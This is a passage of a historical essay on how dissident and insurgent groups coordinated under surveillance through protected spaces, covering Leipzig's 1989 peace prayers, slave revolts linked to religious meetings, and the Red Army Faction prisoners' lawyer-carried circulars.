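- On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered on the square after the prayer, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Prayer for Peace at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig*. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* gives the same figure and mentions banners calling for "An open country with free people".
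- On 25 September people marched through the city. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts this as the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations.
- On 2 October several thousand people marched and chanted. This figure comes from a telex by the head of the Leipzig Stasi, which Stasi Mediathek summarises in *Information über Demonstrationen im Anschluss an das Montagsgebet in Leipzig*. The police broke up the march with water cannon and some violence, and Western journalists could not report on it.
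- On 7 October, the GDR's fortieth anniversary, police used massive violence against demonstrators. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) recalls that the official press wrote of "provocative mobs".
- On 9 October, after the prayers, 70,000 people marched through central Leipzig, again by the estimate of German History in Documents and Images. This time the police let them pass.

A week later tens of thousands marched after prayers in five churches, and the party press reported it in a few neutral lines. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Nobody counted the crowds by a consistent method, so the numbers are rough, but no plausible error would change the trend.

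### Protection without secrecy

The churches offered dissidents very little secrecy. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, holds a Stasi file, *Berichterstattung der Bezirkskoordinierungsgruppe (BKG) über die Friedensgebete in der Nikolaikirche Leipzig*, with reports on the peace prayers at St Nicholas from February to July 1989. Anyone who planned something there had to assume that an informer might be listening. Dissidents kept some of their real secrets elsewhere, in places the Stasi had missed rather than exempted from monitoring. Dale interviewed a postal service printer who had printed a bale of opposition leaflets at work, and cites an organiser who hid lists of supporters under a pillow.

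The churches did offer some protection from punishment. Even when an officer knew every name in a peace circle, the state had to be willing to risk serious consequences to break it up. It valued the churches' social work, and the raid on the Berlin library had shown how badly an attack on church premises could go. The state had less to lose when it acted against protests on the street, where it used water cannon and prison sentences.

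The Stasi may also have underestimated the danger. In its June report, it called the groups "manageable and controllable", and it probably thought sixty known leaders in known buildings were easier to handle than the same people scattered across private flats. If so, good information about the groups made the Stasi more willing to leave them alone.

The churches also provided a fixed time and place. A Stasi lieutenant-general quoted by Dale complained that the peace prayers "don't need to be organized any longer" because people had become used to going there by themselves. Informers can find out who will give the signal and when, but in Leipzig everybody already knew that people would be at St Nicholas at five o'clock on Monday, and knew that everybody else knew it. The Stasi had no invitation to intercept, and people would still have known when to come if it had arrested an organiser. An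 exemption can therefore help a group coordinate even when the overseer has thoroughly infiltrated it, provided the group needs a place to gather more than it needs secrecy.

### Did the groups bring people out?

Many historians give the dissidents much of the credit for the 1989 revolution. Mary Fulbrook, for example, compared their groups to the leaven that raises bread, and Kuhnle holds the Protestant church "in large part responsible" for the revolution's success.

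The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who called the events a "revolution without revolutionaries", and his colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion. In late 1990 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents about autumn 1989 and interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, found that people marched mainly if they were politically discontented and believed that their own action could make a difference. Expecting repression did not affect whether they marched. Opposition groups did little to change what ordinary people thought they would gain or lose by marching, and encouragement came mostly from friends. Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, found that group members were only slightly more likely than others to have demonstrated.

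Dale gathers more evidence for the same view. In another survey, of just over 200 East Germans, 45% had joined at least one demonstration but only 5.5% belonged to a civic organisation. New Forum, the best known of these, was only weeks old. On 24 September its leading members in Leipzig met those of other groups and arranged to meet again on 22 October, but by then Honecker had fallen. In early October Eppelmann, one of the 60 opponents the Stasi called the "hard core", publicly asked citizens to stay away from demonstrations. In the northern town of Schwerin, factory workers told New Forum that they would march on the Monday whatever the group did. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim judge that the civic groups were "out of step with popular demands" throughout the protests.

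Dale accepts that the groups did little to mobilise the crowds of early October but thinks Opp starts his account too late. The lieutenant-general said nobody had to organise the prayers "any longer", which implies that somebody once did. Wonneberger, Führer and other organisers had spent years keeping St Nicholas open to critics of the state, and people from the opposition helped turn the would-be emigrants' protests into demands for change at home. Political groups organised most protests outside Leipzig at least until October, according to one researcher's records.

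Dale also argues that New Forum helped the protests simply by existing. Crowds chanted for its legalisation, including some people who knew hardly anything about its programme. One demonstrator had described the civic groups as raisins sitting on top of a risen dough and taking credit for it, but Dale thinks the groups also helped the protests grow.

Respondents to Opp's survey answered a year after the protests had succeeded, and Lohmann calls the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". After watching a dictatorship collapse, they could easily have persuaded themselves that they had always expected their presence to matter. They were less likely to misremember whether they had belonged to New Forum, so this weakness affects the findings about membership less than those about expectations.

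The two sides disagree mostly about the organisers, and much less about the meeting place. Opp and Gern explain the marches by "spontaneous coordination", in which discontented people turned up at particular times and places without anyone arranging it. This only works if they all have the same time and place in mind, and in Leipzig that was the weekly prayers. If Opp is right that the groups hardly mattered in October, the prayers probably mattered more.

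### How protest reached other towns

Pastors also seem to have helped protest spread. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025) used records of where more than 1,600 Protestant pastors had studied and worked to identify towns whose pastors knew each other. They compared these ties with weekly protest records from 645 towns. A town whose pastors knew pastors in a town that had protested was up to 4.9 percentage points more likely to protest the following week. Because protests were rare, this was a relative increase of more than 60%.

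Rebellious pastors might have moved to rebellious towns. Berlin School of Economics' *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?* explains that the researchers therefore also looked only at ties from first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They also examined pastors who had worked or studied in the same place a few years apart, and found no comparable effect. Ties between pastors who had overlapped mattered even where the Stasi had many informers, and they mattered most far from Leipzig, where people had fewer ways to hear about the marches.

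The researchers estimate that there would have been 380 protests without these ties, instead of 566. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what the church network added, but the estimate is of the effect of friendships among the clergy, not of the exempt rooms, and it counts protests regardless of size.

### What the marches told people at home

Most people in Leipzig never went to a peace prayer, but they could learn how many had marched each Monday. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann analyses 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. Each march revealed some of the discontent that people had been hiding from one another. If more people came than expected, those at home concluded that opposition was wider than they had thought, and some joined the next march. In Lohmann's account, people use the size of the crowd to infer what others think, rather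 than responding to the size itself as they do in a threshold model.

The effect of a march therefore depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that even a small march can set off explosive growth if it is larger than expected, while a movement can collapse if a big march falls modestly short. People also learn little from seeing known dissidents, who will march whatever happens, but a lot from seeing a crowd of moderate neighbours. This may be one reason the marches could grow without much help from the groups.

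A regular meeting makes such comparisons easy. People could measure each Monday's crowd against the last because the day, hour and square stayed the same.

Lohmann's 1997 essay gives a small example of how much expectations can matter. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Anyone who revolts loses an amount between 0 and 1, which differs from person to person, and each person knows only their own. It makes sense for a person to revolt if their loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will revolt, because their action decides the outcome only in that case. Suppose everyone revolts when their loss is below some cut-off c. The chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt is then 36c²(1 − c)⁷, and the cut-off is stable only if c equals that chance.

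This condition holds when c is 0, about 0.036 or about 0.282. At 0, nobody ever revolts. At least three people revolt less than 1% of the time when c is about 0.036, and about 57% of the time when it is about 0.282. The ten people face the same range of costs in each case, and the outcomes differ only because people expect different things of each other.

Opp replied that the model's assumptions are unrealistic and that surveys are better evidence of what the protesters thought. This criticism is fair if the example is meant to describe Leipzig, but the example does show how the sudden reversals Kuran described are possible.

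### Whether it would have happened without the churches

In June 1953, about 500,000 East Germans joined an uprising without a protected meeting place, and the authorities crushed it by force. So mass protest was possible without peace prayers, and the prayers alone could hardly have saved the marchers of 1989 if the Soviet Union had sent in its tanks again. Sächsischer Landtag's *Die Friedliche Revolution in Sachsen* reports that the tanks stayed in their barracks in 1989 because Mikhail Gorbachev refused to help the SED suppress its own people. East Germans were also leaving in large numbers through Hungary that summer, and the economy was in trouble.

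These causes explain the timing much better than the churches do, because the prayers had been going on since 1982 without forcing any leader from power. The churches better explain why the marches started in Leipzig and on Mondays, and why a country with no legal opposition had several hundred experienced activists when the chance came.

If the state had closed St Nicholas in August 1989, the small groups would probably have moved to another parish hall, since earlier attempts to dissolve such groups had only led to new ones. The crowd would probably have found it harder to move, because most of its members didn't know each other and belonged to no group. They would have needed another place that they all expected the others to choose. The workers in Schwerin found one through their factories. In Leipzig it might have taken weeks, at a time when every Monday's turnout affected the next.

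## Religious meetings under slavery: revolts, laws and disputed evidence

Slaveholders in the Americas forbade most gatherings of enslaved people but often let them worship. Some owners felt a religious duty to allow it, others hoped Christianity would make people obedient, and in Britain's colonies the government in London encouraged it. Like the East German churches, these meetings gave people a rare chance to gather. Historians have linked them to four well-known plots and revolts between 1800 and 1832. The evidence is much weaker than for Leipzig, because a lot of it comes from trials in which witnesses could save their lives by naming others.

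### Gabriel's plan in Virginia, 1800

In the summer of 1800 Gabriel, an enslaved blacksmith, planned to lead an armed force into Richmond, Virginia. According to the Library of Virginia, he meant to capture the state Capitol and armoury and hold Governor James Monroe hostage to bargain for the freedom of Virginia's slaves. Hundreds of enslaved people knew of the plan.

Worship was one of the occasions when enslaved people from different farms could meet. In an 1804 law, *An Act further declaring what shall be deemed unlawful meetings of slaves* (Encyclopedia Virginia), Virginia's legislators complained that it was still "a common practice" for slaves to assemble at places of worship at night.

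Encyclopedia Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel* records several enslaved men describing the recruiting in court. One testified that Gabriel invited the men at a meeting to drink grog at a nearby spring, where he proposed an insurrection in three weeks' time and told several of them to enlist others. Another, Ben Woolfolk, discussed the rising with a man named Randolph at Hanover Court House, and again later that day at "a preaching" near Littlepage's Bridge. *Gabriel Prosser Conspiracy*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that Gabriel's brother Martin was a preacher who recruited at funerals and secret religious gatherings.

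Preachings therefore helped the recruiters, but so did a courthouse and a drink at the spring, and Woolfolk could travel to another county to enlist men. The plan would probably have spread without religious meetings, though perhaps more slowly.

Gabriel told one witness that he had nearly 10,000 men. The groups he listed, in Richmond, Caroline County and the coal pits, add up to about 2,100, plus an unspecified number elsewhere. A recruiter has good reason to exaggerate, because some people will join only if they expect many others to.

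Recruiting at gatherings also exposed the plan to people who might report it. Woolfolk testified that two men at the preaching threatened to tell white people. Randolph and others chased them, intending to kill them, until the two said they had not meant it. On 30 August two other enslaved men, Pharoah and Tom, revealed the plan, and *Letter from Mosby Sheppard to James Monroe* relayed the warning. A violent storm the same day kept the conspirators from gathering. Virginia executed 26 people, including Gabriel, according to the Historical Marker Database.

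### Denmark Vesey and the Charleston court, 1822

Some white residents of Charleston, South Carolina, wanted to close the city's independent Black church well before 1822. *Jacobins of the Lowcountry* (Paquette, 2002) describes an October 1820 petition to the state legislature that accused the church's members of being under abolitionist influence. The church stayed open until 1822, when a court of magistrates and property owners concluded that Denmark Vesey, a free Black carpenter, and other lay leaders of the congregation had organised a revolt.

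According to the court, Vesey held secret meetings and read recruits the biblical account of the Israelites' escape from Egypt. The court said the rebels planned to burn the city, kill its white residents and sail to Haiti. One witness had heard that every member of "the African Church" was involved. The authorities arrested 131 men, hanged 35 of them, including Vesey, and exiled another 37, and the church ceased to exist.

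For a long time nearly all historians accepted the plot as real and admired the men the court condemned. Michael P. Johnson (2001), in *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators*, argued that the court had largely created the conspiracy. Johnson compared the *Official Report*, which the court published to defend its work, with the older manuscript record. The manuscript contains no testimony from Vesey and no sign that he had a trial. In July, 45 of the 46 defendants who had not confessed pleaded not guilty, and the court left all of those pleas out of the *Official Report*.

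The court held its prisoners in the workhouse, where owners routinely sent slaves for beatings. William Paul, the first man arrested, denied knowing anything until he had spent a week in solitary confinement. Three prisoners who were not hanged, Monday Gell, Perault Strohecker and Charles Drayton, then supplied about three-quarters of the July testimony. When at least two of them testified against a defendant, the court convicted 92% of the time.

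Gell and Drayton could also coordinate their stories, because officials put them in one cell in the hope of learning more. On 13 July Gell testified that he had kept no list of conspirators and had heard nothing of weapons. About ten days later, after Strohecker had described a list and six pike heads, Gell said he remembered a list and six pikes. The authorities found no weapons or lists to support these claims. Other testimony was hearsay. *Court Proceedings and Testimony regarding the Denmark Vesey Rebellion* (College of Charleston, 2014) records a man named Edwin repeating what Drayton had told him about Gell and Vesey.

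Johnson thinks the court also wanted to protect its reputation. After a US Supreme Court justice and the governor criticised its methods, it arrested more than twice as many people in July as in June. Johnson also suspects that witnesses mentioned the African Church so often because the magistrates kept asking about it. If so, the trial record is almost useless as evidence that anyone used the church to plan a revolt. On Johnson's reading, men met at Gell's shop to hear newspapers read aloud and talk about freedom and Haiti, and the court mistook their talk for a plan.

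Paquette replied that Johnson had ignored evidence from outside the court. Rolla Bennett, an enslaved man in the governor's household, confessed to the minister Benjamin Palmer. A white churchwoman's letters describe Vesey urging Rolla and other churchgoers to join because white people had restricted their religious privileges. The governor and the justice still believed there had been some kind of plot. These are reasonable points, although a condemned man talking to a white minister in jail was hardly speaking freely. Paquette also quotes a magistrate who said that innocent people had come forward to accuse themselves.

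Vesey's biographer Douglas Egerton sides with Paquette, and *Foreshadowing Vesey* notes that both men stress the confessions prisoners made after their convictions. Egerton had earlier written that coerced testimony is "not by definition spurious", which is true but doesn't help anyone decide which parts to believe.

*Power and Confession* (Spady, 2011) answers Johnson better by applying his own standards to the earliest informers. George Wilson told his owner about the plot voluntarily and was never arrested. Joe LaRoche, who went with him, incriminated himself by admitting he might have joined. Both named Rolla Bennett. The lawyer the governor hired for Bennett called four witnesses against LaRoche, but none knew of any grudge between the two men. Spady concludes that Wilson and LaRoche were telling the truth about a planned rising.

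The plot that Spady reconstructs spread through a family. Rolla was married to Amaretta, LaRoche was her former husband, and her brother lived on a plantation on Johns Island, twelve miles from the city. The planners wanted LaRoche to recruit there because he knew the people. Spady found no consensus among historians in 2011. I think the disagreement is reasonable, because the evidence that a small group seriously discussed a revolt is fairly good, while the evidence for the vast organisation the court alleged, or for the church's part in it, is weak.

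### Nat Turner's revolt, 1831

White people in Southampton County, Virginia, seem to have thought religious meetings harmless. According to American Heritage, they found the singing and clapping excessive but believed that their slaves had never been more content. Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in the county, took signs in the sky as instructions to start a revolt.

On the evening of Sunday 21 August 1831, Turner met six associates in the woods at Cabin Pond. At about two in the morning they began entering houses and killing the white people inside. According to the Zinn Education Project, as many as 60 others joined over the next 36 hours, and the rebels killed at least 55 people, 31 of them infants and children. Local militia ended the revolt by noon on Tuesday.

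The last planning meeting took place in the woods, which were a blind spot rather than a place exempted from monitoring. Turner needed only a handful of people to begin, and most of the others joined after the killing had started. The small number of people who knew beforehand may also explain why no informer stopped him. Gabriel had told hundreds of people, and two of them reported him in time, whereas white people in Southampton learned of Turner's plan when his men arrived.

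Religious meetings may have helped earlier by making Turner known and trusted on other farms. This is plausible but hard to establish. The best-known account of his preparations is *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, which a local lawyer, Thomas Gray, published after interviewing him in jail. The Zinn Education Project calls it a biased pamphlet that Gray produced for profit. Unlike in Charleston, a revolt undoubtedly took place. Breen writes in *Nat Turner's Revolt* that more white people died in it than in any other slave revolt in US history.

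### The Baptist War in Jamaica, 1831–32

The strongest case for a religious network comes from Jamaica, where about 30,000 white people ruled ten times as many slaves. Reckord (1968), in *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831*, explains that religious meetings were the only organised activity the slaves could legally hold. Most colonists distrusted the missionaries who had come from Britain to convert the slaves. But a few sympathetic white people had helped the missions get started, and the British government indirectly protected the missions because it wanted to reform slavery. The missionaries knew their position was precarious and taught obedience.

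The missionaries could not supervise all the religious groups that grew up around their chapels. Some mission members held their own meetings on the estates. Converts, often chapel leaders, formed groups among people who didn't attend the missions, and other preachers rejected the missionaries altogether. Colonists had reluctantly accepted meetings under a white minister, but many more were now held with no white person present. People went mainly to worship, in a style that mixed Christianity with African traditions, but they could also talk politics. Reckord calls the network a "ready made political organization" and finds no equivalent in American slave revolts.

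Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Montego Bay, could read, and his followers called him "Daddy". The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* notes that his chapel office also let him move about western Jamaica. He could therefore visit estates whose workers had no ordinary reason to meet one another, which made him a carrier, in this report's terms, as well as a leader.

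During 1831 many enslaved people came to believe that the king had already freed them, or soon would, and that the planters were hiding it. The planters helped spread the idea by holding public meetings against abolition all over the island between July and November, and newspapers printed the speeches. London had sent the governor a royal proclamation in June to calm unrest, but he didn't publish it until December. Thomas Burchell, the missionary in charge of Sharpe's chapel, had left for England in May because of poor health. People expected him back in December with "freedom papers", and the Jamaica Gleaner (2023) writes that Sharpe made good use of such rumours.

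The same article, which draws on the missionary Henry Bleby, describes Sharpe holding his usual prayer meetings and talking to like-minded people afterwards. He secretly planned a general strike in which the slaves would refuse to work after the three-day Christmas holiday unless their masters paid them. BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)* describes a prayer meeting in mid-December after which Sharpe and a chosen group of leaders stayed behind. Sharpe reminded them of earlier revolts, including the 1823 revolt in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, and had them swear on a Bible to follow the plan.

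The prayer meetings gave Sharpe a way to choose people he trusted and a reason for them to be together. The oath committed each leader in front of the others. The leaders came from many plantations and could take the plan home with them. They could easily set a date around Christmas because everyone on the island knew when it was, but the surviving accounts disagree about when the strike was to begin. In Bleby's version, it was to begin after the holiday, but Short (2011), in *Jamaican Christian Missions and the Great Slave Rebellion of 1831–2*, writes that work was to stop on 25 December.

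Sharpe wanted the strikers to use violence only in self-defence. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2015), some of his followers disagreed and were ready to fight. On 27 December somebody set fire to a building on the Kensington estate, and the revolt spread across western Jamaica and out of Sharpe's control. People on neighbouring estates could see a large fire and know that others saw it too, so it worked much better as a signal to act than as a signal to stay calm. Most of the people who now joined in had not taken the leaders' oath to follow Sharpe's plan.

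The Gazette's *This month in history* puts the number involved at up to 60,000, a fifth of the enslaved population. Nobody could have counted them, and the figure probably includes people who only stopped working. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) estimates that the rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates and that soldiers and militia needed several weeks to defeat them. Official figures list 207 enslaved people killed in the fighting and 312 executed afterwards, though Short thinks as many as a thousand may have died. The Baptist Union of Great Britain reports that 14 white people died. The network therefore seems to have been very good at getting people on many estates to act at about the same time, but to have had little control over what they did next.

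The evidence that the original plan was peaceful is weaker than most summaries imply. The theologian Delroy Reid-Salmon, whom the Baptist Union quotes, traces the picture of passive resistance largely to Bleby. White colonists blamed the missionaries for the revolt, so Bleby, a missionary himself, had good reason to insist that the Baptist leader had wanted only a strike. His book also appeared in 1853, more than twenty years after the revolt. He may still be right, but his account is sympathetic to the leader, much as the Charleston court's was hostile to the people it tried.

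Jamaicans also rebelled without the help of chapels. Reckord counts a violent outbreak about every five years on average in the eighteenth century, before the missions had much influence. In 1831 the head slaves on a few estates in Portland, at the opposite end of the island from the western revolt, formed a separate conspiracy. People across the island had heard the rumours of freedom, and many areas had suffered from drought and disease. The network of prayer groups helps most in explaining the size of the western revolt, which broke out where missions and independent meetings were most common. Missions may have flourished there for some other reason that also made revolt easier, so the overlap is not proof. Still, without the prayer groups I would expect several smaller risings on different dates, and probably no general strike.

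The colonists immediately turned against the missionaries. Parliament instead decided in 1833 to end slavery, a decision Ward connects to its wish to prevent another revolt.

### What legislators did about the meetings

Virginia's 1804 act outlawed any meeting of slaves at night, at places of worship or anywhere else. Officers with a warrant could break up these meetings, and a justice could order up to twenty lashes. The act did not apply west of the Blue Ridge mountains.

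The state restricted teaching in April 1831, more than four months before Turner's revolt. The Zinn Education Project's *April 7, 1831* quotes the act, which outlawed meetings to teach free Black people to read or write in a school, a church or anywhere else, "under whatsoever pretext". The article links the act to earlier uprisings and to David Walker's *Appeal*, an 1829 antislavery pamphlet.

After the revolt, Virginia's legislators went much further. *An act to amend an act* (Encyclopedia Virginia, 1832) barred Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or holding meetings for religious or other purposes, even if a church had ordained them. Preachers and anyone who came to listen could receive up to 39 lashes, and anyone could seize a preacher without a warrant. Slaves also needed written permission to hear a white minister at night, unless they went with their owner's household.

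Legislators still allowed some worship. White ministers could teach Black people during the day, owners could hire white people to give religious instruction, and slaves who belonged to the same owner could gather for devotion at any hour. The last exception suggests that legislators worried less about prayer than about Black preachers and contact between plantations. A law like this would have seriously hindered somebody like Sharpe, who carried a plan from one estate to another, but it would not have stopped seven men from meeting in the woods.

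Maryland allowed Black people to attend a religious meeting only if a white preacher, or a respectable white person authorised by the preacher, conducted it, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1831*. Owners could still allow prayers on their own land. As an exception, Black congregations in Baltimore and Annapolis could meet with a white preacher's written permission if they finished by ten at night.

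Nobody seems to have measured what these laws achieved. Slavery and Remembrance's *Rebellions and Conspiracies* describes enforcement as uneven throughout the period of Atlantic slavery. Paquette retells a story about the minister Benjamin Palmer, who defied South Carolina's ban on teaching slaves to read. The governor, Robert Hayne, reportedly told Palmer to do as he pleased, "only keep it to yourself". Virginia's legislators regulated night meetings again 28 years after banning them, so the first ban had presumably not ended them.

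No other slave revolt in the United States, before or after Turner's, killed as many white people. Revolts that deadly were so rare that their absence after a new law is very weak evidence that the law prevented them.

### A record that overseers mostly wrote

If Gabriel's followers had given up before Pharoah and Tom went to Sheppard, historians would probably never have heard of them. Plots abandoned before anyone informed on them are missing from the archives, which makes exempt meetings look less useful for planning than they were and secrecy look harder to keep than it was.

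False alarms distort the record in the other direction. The Supreme Court justice angered the Charleston court by publishing a story about an earlier scare, in about 1810, when a drunk cavalryman blew a bugle and the militia took it for the start of a slave revolt. The militia whipped a passing slave until he named a man called Billy, who owned a horn. The horn was full of cobwebs, but a court hanged Billy. *Reading the rebels* describes equally thin evidence from the British West Indies in 1725. A white woman swore she had heard a man say that his brother had told him a certain slave knew about a rising. It is now hard to tell whether there was any plot.

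In *The World That Fear Made* (2020), the historian Jason Sharples argues that investigators' expectations during such conspiracy scares shaped the stories they drew out of frightened witnesses, so a confession may reflect slaveholders' fears more than slaves' plans. Similar confessions from different colonies are weaker evidence than they appear, because the investigators may all have been looking for the same plot.

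A tainted record doesn't prove there was no plot, though. Spanish officials in Cuba used so much torture during an investigation in 1844 that people remembered it as the Year of the Lash, and generations of Cuban historians dismissed the court papers. Paquette later used documents from archives outside Cuba to argue that a revolutionary movement had existed, even if the officials had got many of its details wrong. Independent evidence of this kind is far more useful than additional confessions. When there is none, it helps to know whether a witness came forward freely, as George Wilson did, or began to talk after a week in solitary confinement.

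People who admired the enslaved have also added doubtful stories. In one popular story, quilts hung outside houses gave coded directions to people escaping slavery. In others, the words of particular songs served as maps. Historians have found no good evidence from the time for either claim.

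## Prisoners and their lawyers, chaplains and visitors

Prison staff can watch people far more closely than the Stasi could watch a parish. They decide who sleeps next to whom, open the mail and stand beside visitors. Yet even very strict prisons usually don't monitor a prisoner's dealings with a lawyer, because the state that runs the prison is often the prisoner's opponent in court. If staff could read a letter in which a defendant admits to being at the scene, prosecutors could use it to build their case. Defendants who expected this would stop telling their lawyers the truth, and their lawyers could not defend them properly.

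Prisons allow chaplains and family visits for other reasons, mainly religious freedom and humanity, and they tend to supervise these contacts more closely. Organised prisoners have used all of them. The groups described here had formed before the police caught their members, so their members already trusted each other a good deal. They mostly needed a way to stay in touch and keep acting as a group after the authorities separated them.

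### The Red Army Faction's circulars

The Red Army Faction (RAF), also called the Baader-Meinhof Group, was a small West German organisation that wanted to overthrow the government by armed struggle. Its bombings in May 1972 killed four members of the US forces and injured more than 70 people (Emmerich, 2013, *The Red Army Faction in Prison*). By mid-June the police had arrested all its leaders, including Andreas Baader, Gudrun Ensslin and Ulrike Meinhof.

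The authorities spread the prisoners over several prisons, kept many of them in solitary confinement and censored what they read. Their lawyers complained in a joint statement that three of the prisoners received newspapers only after staff had cut out every article about RAF trials and similar subjects (Becker, Laubscher and colleagues, 1973).

However, nobody censored mail from defence lawyers beforehand, and several of the lawyers used it to run what they called the Info. According to the notes in *19. Verhandlungstag* (2021), part of an annotated edition of the RAF leaders' trial transcript, the Info let the prisoners exchange circulars, newspaper articles and similar material. A prisoner could write something for the whole group, and the lawyers would pass it on.

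The best evidence of what circulated is the Hamburg higher regional court's judgment against one of these lawyers, Kurt Groenewold. The court gave judgment on 10 July 1978, but the published version gives the wrong year in its title, *Urteil des Hanseatischen Oberlandesgerichts vom 10. Juli 1977* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 1978). Many of the texts dealt with defence tactics, court decisions, press reaction and the prisoners' health. In others the prisoners explained their politics or criticised themselves and each other. A smaller number were unrelated to any trial, such as a plan for organising prisoners politically and papers on explosives and the police.

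The Info mattered most during hunger strikes. Prisoners in separate buildings cannot see whether the others are still refusing food, and a prisoner who suspects the others have given up has little reason to continue. The East Berlin dissidents of 1988, whose lawyer was a Stasi agent, were in a similar position. The RAF prisoners, however, had lawyers who kept them informed, and because the Info was a circular, each prisoner also knew the others had read the same thing.

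The prisoners held their third collective hunger strike from September 1974 to February 1975, demanding an end to isolation. Baader sent the others instructions through the lawyers. In one text he warned that one or two of them might die and predicted that this would change the situation for all the others. In his own circular of 15 October, Groenewold told the prisoners not to resist force-feeding unless they all did so, and gave the aim as a hunger strike "even if someone dies", until the prisons treated them like other inmates. Holger Meins, one of the strikers, died less than four weeks later.

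The group could enforce these instructions. The court found that it excluded people from the "joint defence" if they would not accept its discipline or follow the orders about the hunger strike. Losing the circulars as well would presumably have been a severe punishment for someone in solitary confinement.

### Where the court drew the line

Groenewold's judges had to decide how much of this a defence lawyer could lawfully do. At the time, courts had assigned the lawyers so that nearly all of them represented every defendant in the main trial. The defendants could therefore prepare their case together, and their lawyers could pass texts between them, including explanations of why the defendants had committed the acts in the indictment and even their general political views.

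The judges accepted that lawful circulars would also strengthen the prisoners' sense of belonging and might help sustain their criminal attitude. They thought the state had to tolerate this as long as it allowed a joint defence.

The judges drew the line at texts concerned with new violence to come. They did not accept Meinhof's "provisional fighting programme" because it called for future revolution and did not answer any charge. They regarded the papers on explosives and the police as training material. A lawyer could support the hunger strike and pass on instructions to start or stop it without committing a crime, but Groenewold had also adopted Baader's position that it should continue even if somebody died. The judges thought that the readiness to die bound the prisoners together, and that the group meant to use this solidarity for armed struggle.

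The court convicted Groenewold of supporting a criminal organisation from February 1973 to May 1975 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. He also had to pay 75,000 marks to a fund for the widows and orphans of Hamburg police officers, but could continue to practise law.

The distinction between past and future is sensible, but applying it required reading the mail, and only the lawyers were allowed to do that. Groenewold held back some texts as too dubious, including one about an explosives store. The judges said that a lawyer need not act as the clients' censor, but must not forward material of this kind. In practice, the arrangement depended on the judgement of a lawyer who had adopted the prisoners' vocabulary, such as "isolation torture". The judges believed that Groenewold had honestly thought the circulars were lawful, but they called the mistake grossly negligent.

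They also noted that the criminal texts were only a small part of what Groenewold had distributed. Many of the circulated texts drew on public sources that the censor had checked and the prisoners had received legally. The Info therefore helped separated people discuss the same material and stay loyal to each other more than it supplied them with secret information.

There is much less evidence that the prisoners used it to direct attacks. The conviction was for strengthening the group, not for helping to plan any particular crime. In April 1975 RAF members seized the West German embassy in Stockholm, demanded the release of 26 prisoners and killed two of the staff. The circulars discuss the attack only as a past event. One writer denied that it was a defeat, and another admitted that it was but said the important thing was to keep attacking.

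At their trial, the prisoners described the Info differently, as a substitute for the social contact that isolation had taken from them. They argued that a state that locks people up alone can hardly treat their letters to each other as proof of a conspiracy. They added that the prisons had since let some of them meet in person, and that these meetings did far more to unite them than any circular.

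This argument has some force. Long isolation is very hard on people, and the judges recognised that Groenewold had acted partly out of concern for clients in very poor health. But Baader's texts contained orders as well as relieving loneliness. The prison authorities might have reduced the need for the Info by allowing the prisoners more ordinary company, under supervision. That would have weakened the group's excuse for the Info, but it would also have given them more opportunities to talk.

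### New defence laws and the contact ban

Parliament and the courts restricted defence lawyers before Groenewold was punished. *17. Verhandlungstag* (2021), from the same edition of the transcript, reports that Baader lost three chosen lawyers, Groenewold, Klaus Croissant and Hans-Christian Ströbele, before the main trial opened. Judges excluded them under new rules on lawyers suspected of involvement in their clients' crimes. Another new rule stopped one lawyer from defending several people accused of the same offence. This rule removed the legal basis for the Info, and Groenewold's judges gave that as a reason for suspending his sentence, because the crime could hardly happen again.

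The prisoners objected that parliament had rushed through a special law for their trial and had taken away the lawyers who knew the case. The court also assigned each defendant two lawyers against their will. This put the defendants at a disadvantage, because people are unlikely to confide in lawyers they have rejected.

A 1976 anti-terrorist law went further and let a judge who was not trying the case inspect written material between lawyers and terrorism suspects. This was a compromise between keeping it private and letting the prosecution read it.

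The state closed the exemption altogether in the autumn of 1977. On 5 September, RAF members kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, to force the release of eleven prisoners. As Emmerich describes, courts first banned all visits to RAF prisoners except those by defence lawyers. The government then kept the lawyers out too. No statute allowed this, so the government justified it by necessity. Within weeks, Parliament passed the Prohibition of Contact Act, which let the authorities cut prisoners off from each other and from everyone outside, including their lawyers, while terrorists threatened someone's life.

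Critics had two good objections. Ministers had acted before a law authorized them to, and had overridden judges who wanted to protect legal visits. The ban also left prisoners without legal help when the public was angriest with them and when they might have wanted to challenge the ban itself. Supporters could reply that the kidnappers were bargaining for the release of these prisoners, so a message passed through a lawyer might have led to Schleyer's death.

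The ban probably achieved little. The kidnappers killed Schleyer six weeks after taking him. On 18 October a police unit freed the hostages on an airliner that Palestinian militants had hijacked in support of the RAF's demands. On the same day, guards found the RAF leaders dead in their cells at Stammheim prison, apparently by suicide. The timing suggests that news of the rescue had reached them despite the ban, and Emmerich writes of the "permeability" of the supposedly complete lockdown.

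Later events also suggest that the group could manage without the Info. The violence peaked in 1977, two years after the courts removed the lawyers, and RAF prisoners held further collective hunger strikes in 1981 and 1984–85. Some of the RAF's later members had become radical through campaigns against the first members' prison conditions. Harsher isolation therefore probably helped the group recruit, even as it made the prisoners easier to control.

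### A lawyer, a translator and the Egyptian cease-fire

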